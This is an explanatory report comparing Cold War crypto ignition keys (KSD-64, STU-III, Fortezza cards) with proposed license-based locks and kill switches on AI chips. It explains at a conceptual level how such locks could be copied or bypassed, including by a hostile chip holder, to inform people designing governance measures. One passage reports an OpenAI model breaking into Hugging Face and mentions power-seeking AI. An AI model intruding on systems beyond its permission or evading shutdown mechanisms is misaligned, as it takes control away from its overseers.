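# Crypto ignition keys and locks on AI chips: what separating the key from the device does and does not guarantee

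## What a removable key is, and what is asked of a lock on AI chips

A crypto ignition key, or CIK, is a small removable object that encryption equipment needs in order to work in its secure mode. The official US definition, which NIST's *Cryptographic Ignition Key* reproduces from a government glossary, also allows the key to be an "electronic key". The best-known CIK is the KSD-64, which looks like a plastic toy key and has a memory chip inside. According to Crypto Museum's *KSD-64*, the Minnesota company Datakey Electronics developed it in 1986 for the National Security Agency (NSA) and went on to produce more than a million.

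Most of these keys were used with the STU-III, a secure desk telephone for US officials, contractors and allies. It plugged into an ordinary wall jack and could call any ordinary phone, according to a museum catalogue from the U.S. Department of Defense (2022). Without the key inserted, it worked as an ordinary telephone. To discuss something classified, the caller asked the other party to "go secure". Both put in their keys, turned them and pressed a button marked SECURE. After about 15 seconds, according to the government guidance *Using the STU-III*, a display showed the highest classification level they could discuss.

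An AI accelerator is a specialized chip, such as a data center GPU, for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors, and a developer of leading models may use more than 100,000 of them (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The chip has no ignition key, so anyone who has it, a server to put it in and enough electricity can run it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found no widely deployed technical means of stopping an unauthorized user once a chip had gone abroad. Several researchers have since proposed chips that run only while they have current permission, but these remain proposals. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware off-switches among mechanisms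 that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

The telephone and the chip are very different machines, so this report uses neutral terms that fit both. The *device* is the equipment behind the lock. A *token* is a separate physical object that must be present for the device to work, and a CIK is one kind of token. The *holder* is whoever physically has the device, such as a government office with a STU-III or a company with a building full of accelerators. The *issuer* grants the authorization, and could be a key management center, a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states.

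"Key" has two meanings here. A *cryptographic key* is a number, a string of bits that a cipher needs to scramble or unscramble a message. The KSD-64 is a physical key that also stores a cryptographic key.

### Splitting a secret in two

The ignition key relies on key splitting, which stores a secret in two parts so that either part alone reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 1011. The device draws four random bits, say 0110, and writes them to the token. It then compares the secret with the random bits position by position, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ (an operation called XOR). The device stores the result, 1101, and erases the secret. When the user puts the token back, the device XORs 1101 with 0110 and gets 1011 again.

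Now suppose a thief steals the device without the token and reads out 1101. The secret depends on what the token holds, and the thief can only guess at that. Here are four of the 16 possibilities:

| If the token holds | the secret is |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0001 | 1100 |
| 0110 | 1011 |
| 1111 | 0010 |

Each of the 16 possible tokens leads to a different secret, and because the token's bits are random, no row is likelier than another. All 16 secrets are as likely as they were before the theft. A thief who takes only the token does no better. The device drew 0110 without regard to the secret, so 0110 is compatible with all 16 as well. (This assumes that the secret was random to begin with, as a cryptographic key should be.)

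Cutting the secret in half would be less secure, because a thief with the first half, 10, would have only four candidates to try instead of 16. The course notes *Secret sharing* use this as their example of a bad scheme and give the random-bits method as the one that works.

Four bits is too short for real use, because a thief who also had an intercepted message could try all 16 secrets on it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, which is too many to try.

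The example illustrates the principle, not the STU-III's actual algorithm. According to Crypto Museum, the phone generates a random number, stores it on the KSD-64, and uses it to encrypt the cryptographic keys in the phone's memory. Someone who has only the phone or only the CIK learns nothing about those keys.

The guarantee is strong, but it applies only to someone who has one part alone. It doesn't protect against someone who has both parts, or against copying the token, since a second 0110 works exactly as well as the first. *Secret sharing* also points out that whoever splits the secret knows it and every share of it, so everyone else has to trust that party.

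### Supplying a secret and passing a check

A token that carries half of a split secret supplies a number that the device does not contain, so an engineer could take the phone apart completely without finding it.

Many other tokens only pass a check. The device already contains everything it needs to run, and a component lets it start if the token is acceptable. An old car works this way, so a thief can hot-wire it by closing the circuit that the key would have closed. This makes "ignition key" a slightly misleading name for a CIK, which holds a number that the device needs and that no one can supply by bypassing a check.

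An AI accelerator is more like a car than a cipher machine. A cipher machine needs a secret to do its job, but a processor can multiply matrices without one, so a lock on a processor is by default a check that somebody might bypass.

### Digital signatures

Most proposals for AI chips build that check on a digital signature. The issuer has two related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can verify the signature.

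RSA, one of the older signature methods, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the issuer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. To verify the signature, the recipient cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. A forger who wanted to send "5" instead would need the signature 14, which is computed with the private key. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

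A *license* is a digitally signed message that permits a particular chip to do a limited amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the chip can distinguish an authentic license from a counterfeit if it stores the issuer's public key in memory that the holder cannot alter. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) emphasizes the advantage that the chip contains no secret. A holder who extracts the public key still cannot use it to sign licenses.

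The key splitting in the four-bit example is secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while a signature is secure only as long as the underlying mathematical problem stays hard to solve. Petrie lists quantum computers among the threats and suggests using several different algorithms on the same chip. With any algorithm, a valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not whether that person was authorized to use it.

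### Why anyone wants to gate AI chips

One reason is smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but border controls do little once a chip has left the country. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Smuggling has continued, and in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 Nvidia B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest of a California business owner whom US authorities accuse of helping to smuggle a much larger quantity. A chip that needed regular licenses would be worth far less to a smuggler's final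 buyer, or to a thief, provided that the issuer noticed the diversion or theft and stopped issuing them.

The other reason for a lock is to be able to shut chips down. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. Somebody would then want to stop many chips quickly, including chips whose location nobody knows. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that addresses a similar worry. The bill, introduced after an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, would make the largest AI firms build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use.

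Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not cut the electricity both quickly and lawfully, though this sounds simpler than locking the chips. In two recent events, on-site backup power also kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection.

A chip that needs a license stops by itself when the license runs out, so nobody has to find the chip or get a signal to it. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch and argues that nothing else is reliable for chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place.

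### Copying, coercion and insider misuse

Three questions apply equally well to a plastic key and to a signed license.

**Can anyone duplicate the authorization?** The KSD-64 was a plain memory chip with no processor, and Crypto Museum describes a desktop reader that could clone one. Any protection against copying therefore had to come from the telephone or the people around it. A license is even easier to copy because it is a file, and files can be copied perfectly. It must therefore not work on a second chip or work more than once on the same chip.

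**Can someone coerce a person into handing over the authorization or using it?** A cryptographic check gives the same result whether the user is willing or under threat. The usual remedy is to require more than one person. *Secret sharing* gives the example of a missile launch in which two operators must turn keys in locks too far apart for one person to reach, so threatening one operator is not enough. More generally, a system can require a *quorum*, the minimum number of separate parties who must agree before an authorization is valid. Petrie recommends one for the keys that sign licenses. A quorum helps only to the extent that the parties are independent, since a government can give several of its officials the same order.

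With AI chips, someone could also force the issuer to withhold licenses from a legitimate holder. How worrying that is depends on who the issuer would be and what rules would bind it. The debate over kill switches has made little progress on these questions. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

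**Can an insider misuse legitimate access?** CIA's *KW-7 and KW-26 Crypto Machines* records that the convicted spy John Walker sold key cards for the KW-7, an American cipher machine, to the Soviet Union from 1967 to 1985. Prosecutors in the Taiwanese smuggling case call a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure". For a licensing scheme, the worst insider would be somebody with access to the issuer's private key, who could produce unlimited licenses that would all pass the chip's check.

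### The outsider and the holder

How well a lock does on these tests depends on whom it has to stop. The lock on a secure telephone has to stop outsiders, such as a thief, a visitor, or a cleaner paid by a foreign intelligence service. The holder of the phone wants the lock to work. An official who loses a CIK has good reason to report it, and the rules in *Using the STU-III* require it.

The adversary of a lock on an AI chip may well be the chip's holder, who keeps it in a private building, can work on it for months, may own thousands of spares to practise on, and will not report anything. Chip security has traditionally protected users' data from other people, but when rules are enforced on AI chips, "the users themselves could be attackers", as O'Gara and colleagues put it. Some commercial products already have locks against the holder, such as the iPhone hardware that blocks unauthorized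 applications, but CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms do not typically have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

Hostile holders also vary, and O'Gara and colleagues describe them using a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others. Holders at the mild end spend little on attacks and are very anxious to avoid detection. Those further along will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those at the far end will spend heavily and do not care who knows.

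How good a lock has to be depends partly on where its holder falls on this scale. A *tamper-proof* device blocks interference or makes itself unusable in response, while a *tamper-evident* one only shows traces of interference afterwards. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard when the holder is a state, as in international nuclear inspections, and that against companies and criminal groups it is enough to make breaking the lock cost more than complying. Tamper evidence seems reasonable for a government that has signed an agreement and would be embarrassed to be caught breaking it. It offers much less against a government at the far end of the scale, which would carry on despite leaving traces.

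The large number of chips an attacker needs helps the defender, though. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, with a secret billion-dollar project as the main opponent, so one chip opened in a laboratory does not count as a failure. Ansari agrees that physically editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, even for a state. Ansari thinks the more serious danger from states is a backdoor inserted at the design stage or in the factory, where a single change reaches every chip in the production run.

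## The KSD-64 and the STU-III secure telephone

The American government had secure telephones before the STU-III, but they cost too much to give to many people. The first model, the STU-I, cost about $35,000, according to Crypto Museum's *STU-III*. Its successor, the STU-II, still cost $13,000 and needed a large cabinet of electronics in addition to the desk unit. In 1982 Deputy Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci allocated $120 million to buy 5,000 STU-IIs, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1999).

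In 1984 the NSA began an accelerated program, the Future Secure Voice System, to secure American voice communications by the end of the decade. According to the Department of Defense Security Institute's *STU-III Handbook for Industry* (1997), the new phone was to be about the size of an ordinary desk telephone, easy to use and cheap, with a target price of $2,000.

Walter Deeley, then the NSA's deputy director for information security, led the STU-III project. He took it from concept to reality within three years, when five or more was usual, according to NSA's *Walter Deeley*. Johnson credits him with the decision to let private industry build the phone. AT&T, RCA and Motorola each sold a competing model that could call the others securely. Production began in 1987, a year after a government instruction required defense contractors to send classified information only over NSA-approved encryption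 equipment. Crypto Museum puts the total at more than 200,000 phones. They remained in use until December 31, 2009.

If every desk has a cheap secure phone, many of those phones will be left overnight in ordinary offices, where cleaners and visitors come and go. In a classified 1981 lecture, before the STU-III existed, the NSA called the ignition key particularly attractive for offices whose walls and guards could not reliably keep unauthorized people away from cipher equipment.

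### One object, several jobs

KSD stands for "key storage device", and 64 refers to the device's memory of about 64,000 bits. It is a plastic key with 28 electrical contacts along its shaft. The user pushes it into a slot in the phone and gives it a quarter turn, which connects the memory chip to the phone's electronics. A blank key cost about $25.

The KSD-64's chip is erasable, so the same device can do different jobs at different times, and users named it after what it held at the time. The Department of Defense Security Institute acknowledges that the key shape is incidental and perhaps even confusing, because "key" in the name refers to a cryptographic key.

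The table lists the main uses. Most of the classifications come from the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Instruction for the Secure Telephone Unit (STU-III) Type 1* (1998). The CRYPTO marking identifies cryptographic keys that protect government communications and are subject to special handling rules even when unclassified.

| What the KSD-64 holds | What it does | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|
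| Nothing | Spare | Unclassified, no controls |
| Seed key | Lets a new phone make a secure call to the key management center only | Unclassified, marked CRYPTO, on a central register |
| Operational key | Lets a phone make secure calls to other STU-IIIs at once | Up to Top Secret, marked CRYPTO, on a central register |
| CIK | Unlocks the secure mode of a phone it has been paired with | Unclassified, on a local register |
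| Master CIK | Works as a CIK, makes further CIKs and changes some security settings | Needs storage suited to the highest classification the phone can protect |

A KSD-64 that carries a seed key or an operational key is called a *fill device* because it loads the key into a phone that has none. It normally works only once, since the key moves into the phone's memory and leaves the KSD-64 blank. The blank KSD-64 can then become a CIK.

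Each phone could hold two to four *keysets*, depending on the manufacturer. A keyset is a cryptographic key and the identifying details of its users. Two groups with different clearances could therefore share a phone, and a CIK made for one group's keyset would not open the other's. Each keyset could have up to eight CIKs, or seven and a master.

Any one of the eight CIKs could unlock the phone by itself. Extra CIKs were convenient for offices with several users, but they didn't add security the way a quorum requirement would, and each was another key that could be lost. The U.S. Air Force normally expected two per phone and required a commander's written permission for more. It also allowed a CIK to open several phones if one person kept it at all times.

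Losing a master CIK was worse than losing an ordinary one, because anyone with both the master and the phone could make more CIKs. An office could operate without a master, or create one to change settings and then delete it immediately.

### From seed key to zeroized phone

Before a new STU-III could make secure calls, the organization that owned it had to order a seed key from the NSA's key management center. The center was at first on a contractor's premises in Waltham, Massachusetts. Johnson writes that the NSA moved it in 1988 to a 1950s bomb shelter near Finksburg, Maryland.

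The center combined cryptographic material from the NSA with up to three lines of text identifying the customer, such as a company, division and job title. It gave the resulting key a unique number, wrote the key to a KSD-64, and sent the device by registered mail or military courier. The recipient checked the package for signs of tampering, put the KSD-64 into the phone and turned it to load the seed key. The recipient then had three to ten minutes, depending on the model, to finish the process and make the first CIK. Anyone who took longer lost the seed key and had to start again with another. The time limit meant that a phone did not hold a cryptographic key for long without a CIK to lock it.

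The user then left the CIK in place and called the center, the only place the phone could call securely with a seed key. During the call, the center replaced the seed key with an operational key, which let the phone make secure calls to any other STU-III.

The NSA could also mail out operational keys, and the U.S. Air Force allowed this for special operations that needed anonymity and for places that couldn't call the center. But a thief who intercepted an operational key could use it immediately, whereas a stolen seed key first had to be converted by calling the NSA. The center recorded every conversion, including the phone's serial number, and regularly sent each customer a list of its converted keys. If a seed key on the list was still in the customer's safe, the customer had to report it at once.

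As Johnson describes it, a working phone needed both a plastic key (the CIK) unique to that phone and an operational key that the center produced on demand. An office made its own CIKs and handed them out without asking the NSA, so the CIK gave the NSA little direct say in who used the phone. The NSA's control came from the operational key, which only the center could supply. A license for an AI chip is more like the operational key than the CIK, because it also comes from a distant issuer and has to be renewed.

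#### The secure call

During the 15-second wait before a secure conversation, each phone confirmed that the other was a STU-III and that its key was not on a list of compromised keys. The two phones then created a new cryptographic key for that call alone. Wilmot (1986), in *STU-III System Level Description and Network Applications*, calls the keying algorithm FIREFLY II. Johnson says the STU-III was based on a public-key algorithm, which lets two machines agree on a secret without having shared one beforehand.

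The key for the call disappeared when the call ended. *Using the STU-III* points out that this left no sheet or tape of call keys to steal, unlike in the older systems whose keys the Walker spy ring sold. When the users hung up, the phone wrote a new value to the CIK, so they had to wait at least two seconds before pulling it out. If they pulled it out sooner, the CIK stopped working.

Each phone also displayed the other's identifying details throughout setup, then just the first line for the rest of the call. Because these details identified the phone and not the person holding it, an intruder with both the phone and its CIK would have appeared under the rightful user's name, as would an official speaking under threat. The U.S. Air Force told users to judge for themselves whether the other party needed to know the information.

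Crypto Museum knows of no report that anyone broke the STU-III's encryption. But every call began unencrypted, so eavesdroppers could listen until the callers switched to secure mode. jproc.ca's *STU III (Secure Telephone and KSD-64)* repeats a defector's account that foreign intelligence services could not break the encrypted conversations but got a "bonanza" from what people said before going secure. Intercept staff could identify the numbers that had STU-IIIs and concentrate on those.

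#### Renewal

An operational key lasted one year. To renew it, the user inserted a CIK and dialed a toll-free number. The phone switched to secure mode automatically, and the center sent it a new key, usually in less than a minute. Existing CIKs kept working after the renewal.

The expiry date was not very strict. According to the Department of Defense Security Institute, the center would still renew a key that was a month or two late. A phone with an expired key could evidently still go secure, because users had instructions for when the display showed that the other party's key had expired more than two months earlier. They were to ask the other party to hang up, call the center for a new key and then call back.

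That seems a sensible choice for a telephone whose holder wants to follow the rules, since a phone that shut off at a set time could fail an official in the middle of a crisis. But a lock meant to restrain its own holder could not rely on the holder, or a friend of the holder, to read a warning on a screen and hang up.

#### Zeroization

The STU-III had a button on the back or the underside that zeroized the phone, meaning it erased the phone's cryptographic keys. A backup battery normally preserved the keys when somebody unplugged the phone, but the button bypassed the battery. The instructions were to press the button if the phone was in danger of falling into hostile hands, before transferring the phone to another part of the organization, and usually before shipping it.

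The Department of Defense Security Institute notes that phones were also zeroized by accident, typically when a curious employee played with the buttons. A zeroized phone needed another seed key and a new set of CIKs, so the institute suggested keeping spare fill devices on hand.

Zeroizing gave more protection than taking out the CIK, because it left nothing in the phone for a stolen CIK to unlock later. But someone needed the time and means to do it. Motorola's cellular model, with its encryption unit in the trunk of a car, had no emergency button. The U.S. Air Force told users about to be overrun to zeroize the phone through its menus, or at a minimum to break the shaft of the CIK. Breaking the plastic is less certain than erasing the memory. In its advice on unused seed keys, the Department of Defense Security Institute warned that smashing a KSD-64 might not destroy the key stored in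 it.

### What the CIK contained

Public accounts differ on what the phone wrote to a CIK. According to the Department of Defense Security Institute, it was an electronic "password" that the phone also stored. When the user next wanted to secure a call, the phone checked that the two copies were identical. According to Crypto Museum, it was a random number used to encrypt the cryptographic keys in the phone.

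The difference matters when a thief has the phone and can open it, but not to an ordinary user or a thief who has found only a CIK. If the phone only compares passwords, its memory contains the cryptographic keys in readable form, and a skilled engineer might extract them without passing the comparison, much as a thief can hot-wire a car. If the number on the CIK encrypts the keys, the thief finds only their encrypted version, and the number needed to decrypt them isn't in the phone.

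The best evidence on this point comes from the NSA's lectures, which the government released in 2008, with more of the text released in 2015. The first volume is Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973). The second volume, from 1981, describes a token that holds a 128-bit sequence, different for each user. When the user removes the token, the machine adds this sequence to its own cryptographic key "mod 2" (the XOR operation from the four-bit example), so it keeps the key only in encrypted form.

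This is key splitting, but the lecture predates the STU-III and covers two earlier machines, the KY-70 and the STU-II. For the KY-70, the NSA chose the sequence and sent it to the user on the token, so the staff who loaded the token could have copied the sequence. The STU-II generated its own sequence, which gave better protection against insiders because nobody at the NSA had to handle it. Crypto Museum describes the STU-III phone as generating the random number itself, which matches the STU-II's method.

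The repair rules also suggest that the keys stored in a phone were unreadable once its CIKs were removed. The U.S. Air Force did not require security clearances for technicians who maintained the phones, unless the work itself involved classified material. Before a phone went for repair, its users were to zeroize it if possible, or otherwise make sure that an authorized person removed and protected the CIKs. If the phone had still held Top Secret keys in readable form, removing the CIKs would not have protected those keys from an uncleared technician who opened it.

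The handbook's account of the password can't be literally true of the number that encrypted the phone's keys. If the phone kept an identical copy of that number, it would contain both parts of the secret, and a thief would not need the CIK. The phone may also have made a separate comparison, and the KSD-64 had ample room for this, since 128 bits take up only 1/512 of its memory. But "password" seems more likely to have been a simplification for office security staff. The handbook's password and the sequence in the NSA lecture both change with use, which suggests that they are the same thing. The STU-III's CIK was therefore very probably one part of a split secret, although the lecture can't prove this because it predates the phone.

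### Unclassified apart, classified together

The split was useful in practice because neither the STU-III nor its CIK was classified by itself, even when the phone had a Top Secret key in its memory. The phone was still a controlled item with a serial number, and its loss was a matter for the NSA, but an office could look after it much as it would a computer. Once a user put the CIK into the phone and turned it, the combination became classified at the level of the cryptographic key in the phone, and an authorized person had to watch over it as they would a secret document.

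How carefully a user had to store a CIK depended on where the phone was:

- Authorized users could carry the CIK with them and take it home. The U.S. Air Force let people put it on a personal key ring. Officials with a STU-III at home and no approved safe were to keep the CIK on them, and at night to leave it wherever they left their cash and credit cards.
- If they stored it in a different room from the phone, a locked desk or cabinet was sufficient. jproc.ca compares this to the care that people take of a credit card.
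- If they stored it in the same room as the phone, they had to protect it at the highest classification level that the phone could handle. For the Air Force, this meant an approved security container.

The storage rules were meant to make it unlikely that anyone would get both the key and the phone. Although the key was unclassified, it had to be kept in a safe if it was stored in the same room as the phone, because a burglar who broke into that room could otherwise take both. If the key was stored in a different room, a desk drawer was enough.

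For the same reason, users had to ship the CIK separately from its phone, or carry it separately if they were transporting both themselves. In the U.S. Air Force, leaving a CIK in an unattended phone for more than five minutes was a reportable security incident.

If a CIK went missing, the office deleted it from the phone so that it no longer worked. The other CIKs still did, and nobody had to inform the NSA unless there were signs of espionage or sabotage. Losing a phone was more serious, and not only because a phone cost about a hundred times as much as a CIK. Somebody else might now have the phone that matched the CIKs still in the office, so the U.S. Air Force told users to erase those CIKs. Users who couldn't do so had to protect the CIKs at the classification level of the key in the missing phone until they either found and zeroized that phone or erased the CIKs using another one.

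A phone cannot detect whether its CIK is in the next room or in a drawer underneath it. The two stayed separate only because users followed the rules, and most of them had good reason to. This separation did not protect against an authorized user who wanted to misuse the phone, because that person legitimately had both parts.

### The compromised key list

Deleting a CIK was enough when only the CIK was missing. If somebody might have obtained an operational key, or a phone together with its CIK, the NSA had to revoke the key remotely, which it did by changing what all the other phones would accept.

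Every key from the center had a unique number. When the NSA decided that a key might be compromised, it added the number to the compromised key list. Each phone received the current list whenever it called the center. At the start of every secure call, the two phones also compared their lists, and the one with the newer list updated the other. A phone that had not called the center for months could therefore get the current list from the first up-to-date phone it connected to.

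According to the Department of Defense Security Institute, no other STU-III could set up a secure call with a phone whose key was on the list. The phone at the other end displayed a warning, and its user was to hang up immediately and call the NSA.

The revoked phone itself did not have to change. It might still have its operational key and a CIK that fitted, and it could still make ordinary calls. But a secure call takes two phones, and modifying the stolen one would not alter the list in any of the others. The phones that enforced the revocation belonged to people who wanted it to work, so it was much easier to defend than a lock on a device in the thief's possession.

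The NSA could list a stolen key only after someone reported it, so the system did not protect against unnoticed thefts. The list also took time to spread, and two phones with old lists could presumably still connect. The U.S. Air Force notes that only phones that had received their key electronically from the center could participate fully in recovering from a compromise. Users who had loaded an operational key from a KSD-64 were to call the center as soon as they could.

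Two stolen phones with old revocation lists might even have been able to keep calling each other indefinitely. This would hardly have troubled the NSA, because a stolen STU-III was valuable for the access it gave to American officials, and two thieves talking privately had no such access. But a building full of stolen AI accelerators can train a model without any outside chip, so a list of revoked chips would achieve nothing unless the stolen chips themselves enforced it.

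## Copying the key: from the KSD-64 to the KSV-21 card

Revocation works only if somebody notices that a CIK is missing, which won't happen if a thief copies it and leaves the original on its owner's key ring.

The KSD-64 did nothing to prevent copying. It had no processor of its own, so any machine with the right socket could read its contents. Datakey sold such a machine, the PKS-703. According to Crypto Museum, it was a small plastic box that plugged into a PC and could erase, write to, read or clone a KSD-64. There was a good reason to sell it, since whoever loaded keys onto blank KSD-64s needed equipment to do so, but a machine that can write to a memory chip can generally read one too.

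Datakey's founder, Bill Flies, had the idea for a portable erasable memory after seeing people write their passwords on paper, according to Crypto Museum's *Datakey*. Anyone who can read a CIK can copy it, as with a written password, although the CIK is longer and more durable.

The unusual plastic body was not very hard to copy either. In 2019 John McMaster, an American collector who was short of spare keys, made a replica that worked in a civilian model of the STU-III, according to the electronics site Hackaday. The replica gave him no access to anyone's calls, because it did not contain the number that a particular phone had written to a particular CIK. But it shows that the phone's security could not depend on the keys being hard to make.

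### A password that changes with every call

The telephone provided the protection against copying. According to the Department of Defense Security Institute, the phone changed the password on the CIK every time the user went secure and kept a copy of the new password. The two passwords had to match at the next secure call.

Suppose a visitor copies an official's CIK on Monday night, when the password is 17. What happens next depends on who makes the next secure call from that phone:

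| | Phone | Original CIK | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night, just after the copying | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| The official makes the next secure call | 42 | 42 | 17 |
| The visitor makes the next secure call | 42 | 17 | 42 |

If the official calls first, the copy stops working. The official's own CIK still works, so the official may never learn of the copy.

If the visitor calls first, the copy becomes the working CIK, and the visitor can keep using it until the official next tries to make a secure call, when the official's CIK fails.

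The U.S. Air Force told its users that if a working CIK suddenly failed, the CIK or the phone might have malfunctioned, or somebody might have used a copy. Either way, the office was to delete the failed CIK from the phone promptly. The phone could not distinguish the copy from the original, so deleting one disabled both. The office's other CIKs kept working.

The changing password probably also protected against a thief who had an old copy of the CIK, stole the phone and took it apart. If the password was one part of a split secret, as seems likely, the phone had to change its own part whenever it changed the CIK's part. In the earlier four-bit example, the secret was 1011, the token held 0110 and the device held 1101. If the next call writes 1000 to the token, the device must store 0011, because 0011 XOR 1000 gives 1011. A thief who combines the old copy, 0110, with the stolen device's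 0011 gets 0101, which is wrong and no better than a guess.

### What the changing password missed

The rule did not prevent anyone from copying a CIK, and it did not prevent the first use of a copy. By the time the official's CIK failed, the visitor might have spent an evening calling other government offices under the official's name. (The visitor could not decrypt the official's earlier calls, since each had its own key, which the phones had discarded.)

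The warning was also easy to misread. A user who pulled out the CIK within two seconds of the end of a call would see the same symptom, and this must have been far more common than espionage. The Air Force did not require offices to report a failed CIK to the NSA unless there were signs of espionage or sabotage. That was reasonable, since the NSA would otherwise have received many reports about hasty users. But if an office blamed a glitch and made the official another CIK without deleting the old one, the copy would have kept working.

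How long a copy stayed useful depended on how often the owner used the original. Each CIK had its own password, so a call made with one CIK did not invalidate a copy of another. If a spare CIK sat in a drawer for months, a copy of it would work that whole time, even if the phone was in daily use. The Air Force had units check once a year that users still had their CIKs, which would reveal a missing CIK but not a copied one. The risk of an undetected copy of a spare is a good argument for the Air Force's usual limit of two CIKs per phone.

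The rule also did not detect borrowing. If someone took the original CIK from a desk, made a call and put it back, the CIK and the phone would still match.

A copied master CIK was more dangerous because it could be used to make further CIKs, which would have their own passwords and would presumably survive the deletion of the master. An office could find these extra CIKs by comparing the phone's list of CIKs with its own records. The Air Force required each unit to record every CIK it created and who had it.

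In the terms used for AI chips, the changing password was tamper-evident, but the evidence was easy to miss. It worked best on a phone used regularly by someone who took a CIK's failure seriously.

### Pairing and deletion

Pairing limited the damage more reliably. A CIK worked with only one keyset of one phone, so a copy was useful only to someone who could get to that phone. To use the copy, a foreign intelligence service had to send someone back to an American office, preferably before the official's next secure call, and that person might be caught.

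The exception was the "interoperable" CIK, which opened several phones. A copy of one would threaten all of those phones, and the office would have to delete the CIK from each. The Air Force therefore required a record of which phones each CIK could open.

Deletion worked on both lost and copied CIKs because it changed the phone, not the token. Nobody had to find the missing CIK or know how many copies there were. For the same reason, whatever prevents the reuse of a license must be in the AI chip, not in the license.

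### Putting the encryption in the card

The NSA developed the Secure Terminal Equipment (STE) in the early 1990s to succeed the STU-III. L-3 Communications built it from 1994, and Crypto Museum's *STE* estimates that 400,000 were made. The STE replaced the STU-III's keyhole with a slot for a PCMCIA card, the type of expansion card that laptops of the time used.

According to jproc.ca's *STE (Secure Terminal Equipment)*, the phone's cryptography is on the card, which buyers obtained separately. An STE without its card therefore has neither the encryption algorithms nor the keys, and works only as an ordinary telephone. It is neither classified nor restricted in that state, although an empty STU-III was still a controlled item. In 2011, when the government was still using STEs, new ones were turning up at European flea markets.

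The cards belonged to the Fortezza family, which dates from 1993. The STE used a version called Fortezza Plus, or KOV-14, which was suitable for information up to Top Secret. Crypto Museum's *Fortezza* shows that a Fortezza card contained a cryptographic processor, memory, and a clock with its own battery. The clock was meant to stop anyone from giving the card a false date, for example to make an expired credential look current.

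By 2008 the KSV-21 was replacing the KOV-14. Crypto Museum's *KSV-21* (2019) describes the newer card as tamper-resistant, meaning it is designed to make physical interference difficult. The card can encrypt 80 million bits per second, and the STE sends at most 128,000, so the card can easily encrypt the whole call.

A card with a processor can use a secret without revealing it. Suppose a card holds the private key from the earlier RSA example, 7, and a machine has to check whether the card is genuine. The machine sends the number 4, and the card sends back the signature, 16, which the machine verifies. An eavesdropper now knows that the right response to 4 is 16, but next time the machine will send a different number. If it sends 5, the right response is 14, which the eavesdropper cannot compute. A KSD-64 cannot compute anything, so it could only send the 7 itself, and the eavesdropper could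 then impersonate it.

(The Fortezza cards used a different signature algorithm, but the principle is the same.)

The secret does not have to leave the card, but it could. Crypto Museum's list of Fortezza functions includes loading and extracting private keys. There were also authorized duplicates, which appear in the inventory rules of the *Operational Security Doctrine for the FORTEZZA User PCMCIA Card* (2001), issued by NSTISSC, the US government committee responsible for the security of national security systems. Anyone with a PKS-703 could copy a CIK, but copying a Fortezza card required either the help of the people who programmed it or the ability to defeat its hardware.

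### The card as the thing to steal

A stolen CIK is useless without the phone it belongs to, but a stolen KSV-21 contains both the keys and the means of using them. The thief then needs only an STE, perhaps a secondhand one, unless the card is also tied to a particular phone. The main obstacle is the PIN that the user must enter before the card will work.

The NSTISSC rules for the ordinary Fortezza card show how the government handled this kind of card, but they explicitly exclude Fortezza Plus, so the details for the STE may have differed. The PIN had to be 7 to 12 digits long. Users were supposed to memorize it and could not write it on the card or anywhere near the computer. A card for classified work was unclassified while locked and became classified when the user unlocked it with the PIN.

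This closely resembles the rule for the STU-III, under which the phone and the CIK were unclassified when apart and classified when together, except that the card now takes the place of the phone and the PIN that of the CIK.

A PIN is much shorter than the number on a CIK, though. A seven-digit PIN has only 10 million possible values. The card disabled itself after 10 wrong attempts in a row, so a thief had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a random seven-digit PIN. (Crypto Museum gives the limit as nine.) But a thief who found a way around the limit could easily try all 10 million values with a computer.

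The two tokens are secure for different reasons. If the STU-III did split its secret, a stolen phone does not contain the number on the CIK. A thief who has only a KSV-21 has the whole secret, so security depends on whether the card's hardware can keep the thief from extracting it. This is a weaker kind of guarantee, and most locks on AI chips would have to rely on it too, since the holder has the entire chip.

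The cards had one advantage over a locked AI chip in that their hardware did not have to resist attack forever. If an organization could not account for a card within 15 days of a required inventory, the issuer put the card's certificates on a revocation list so that other users would know not to trust them. But a revoked card could presumably still decrypt old messages that a thief had intercepted.

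Cards that were hard to copy also made inventories easier. NSTISSC let users prove they still had their cards by sending the issuer a digitally signed message. A signature made with a copyable token would be much weaker evidence, because the sender might have only a copy.

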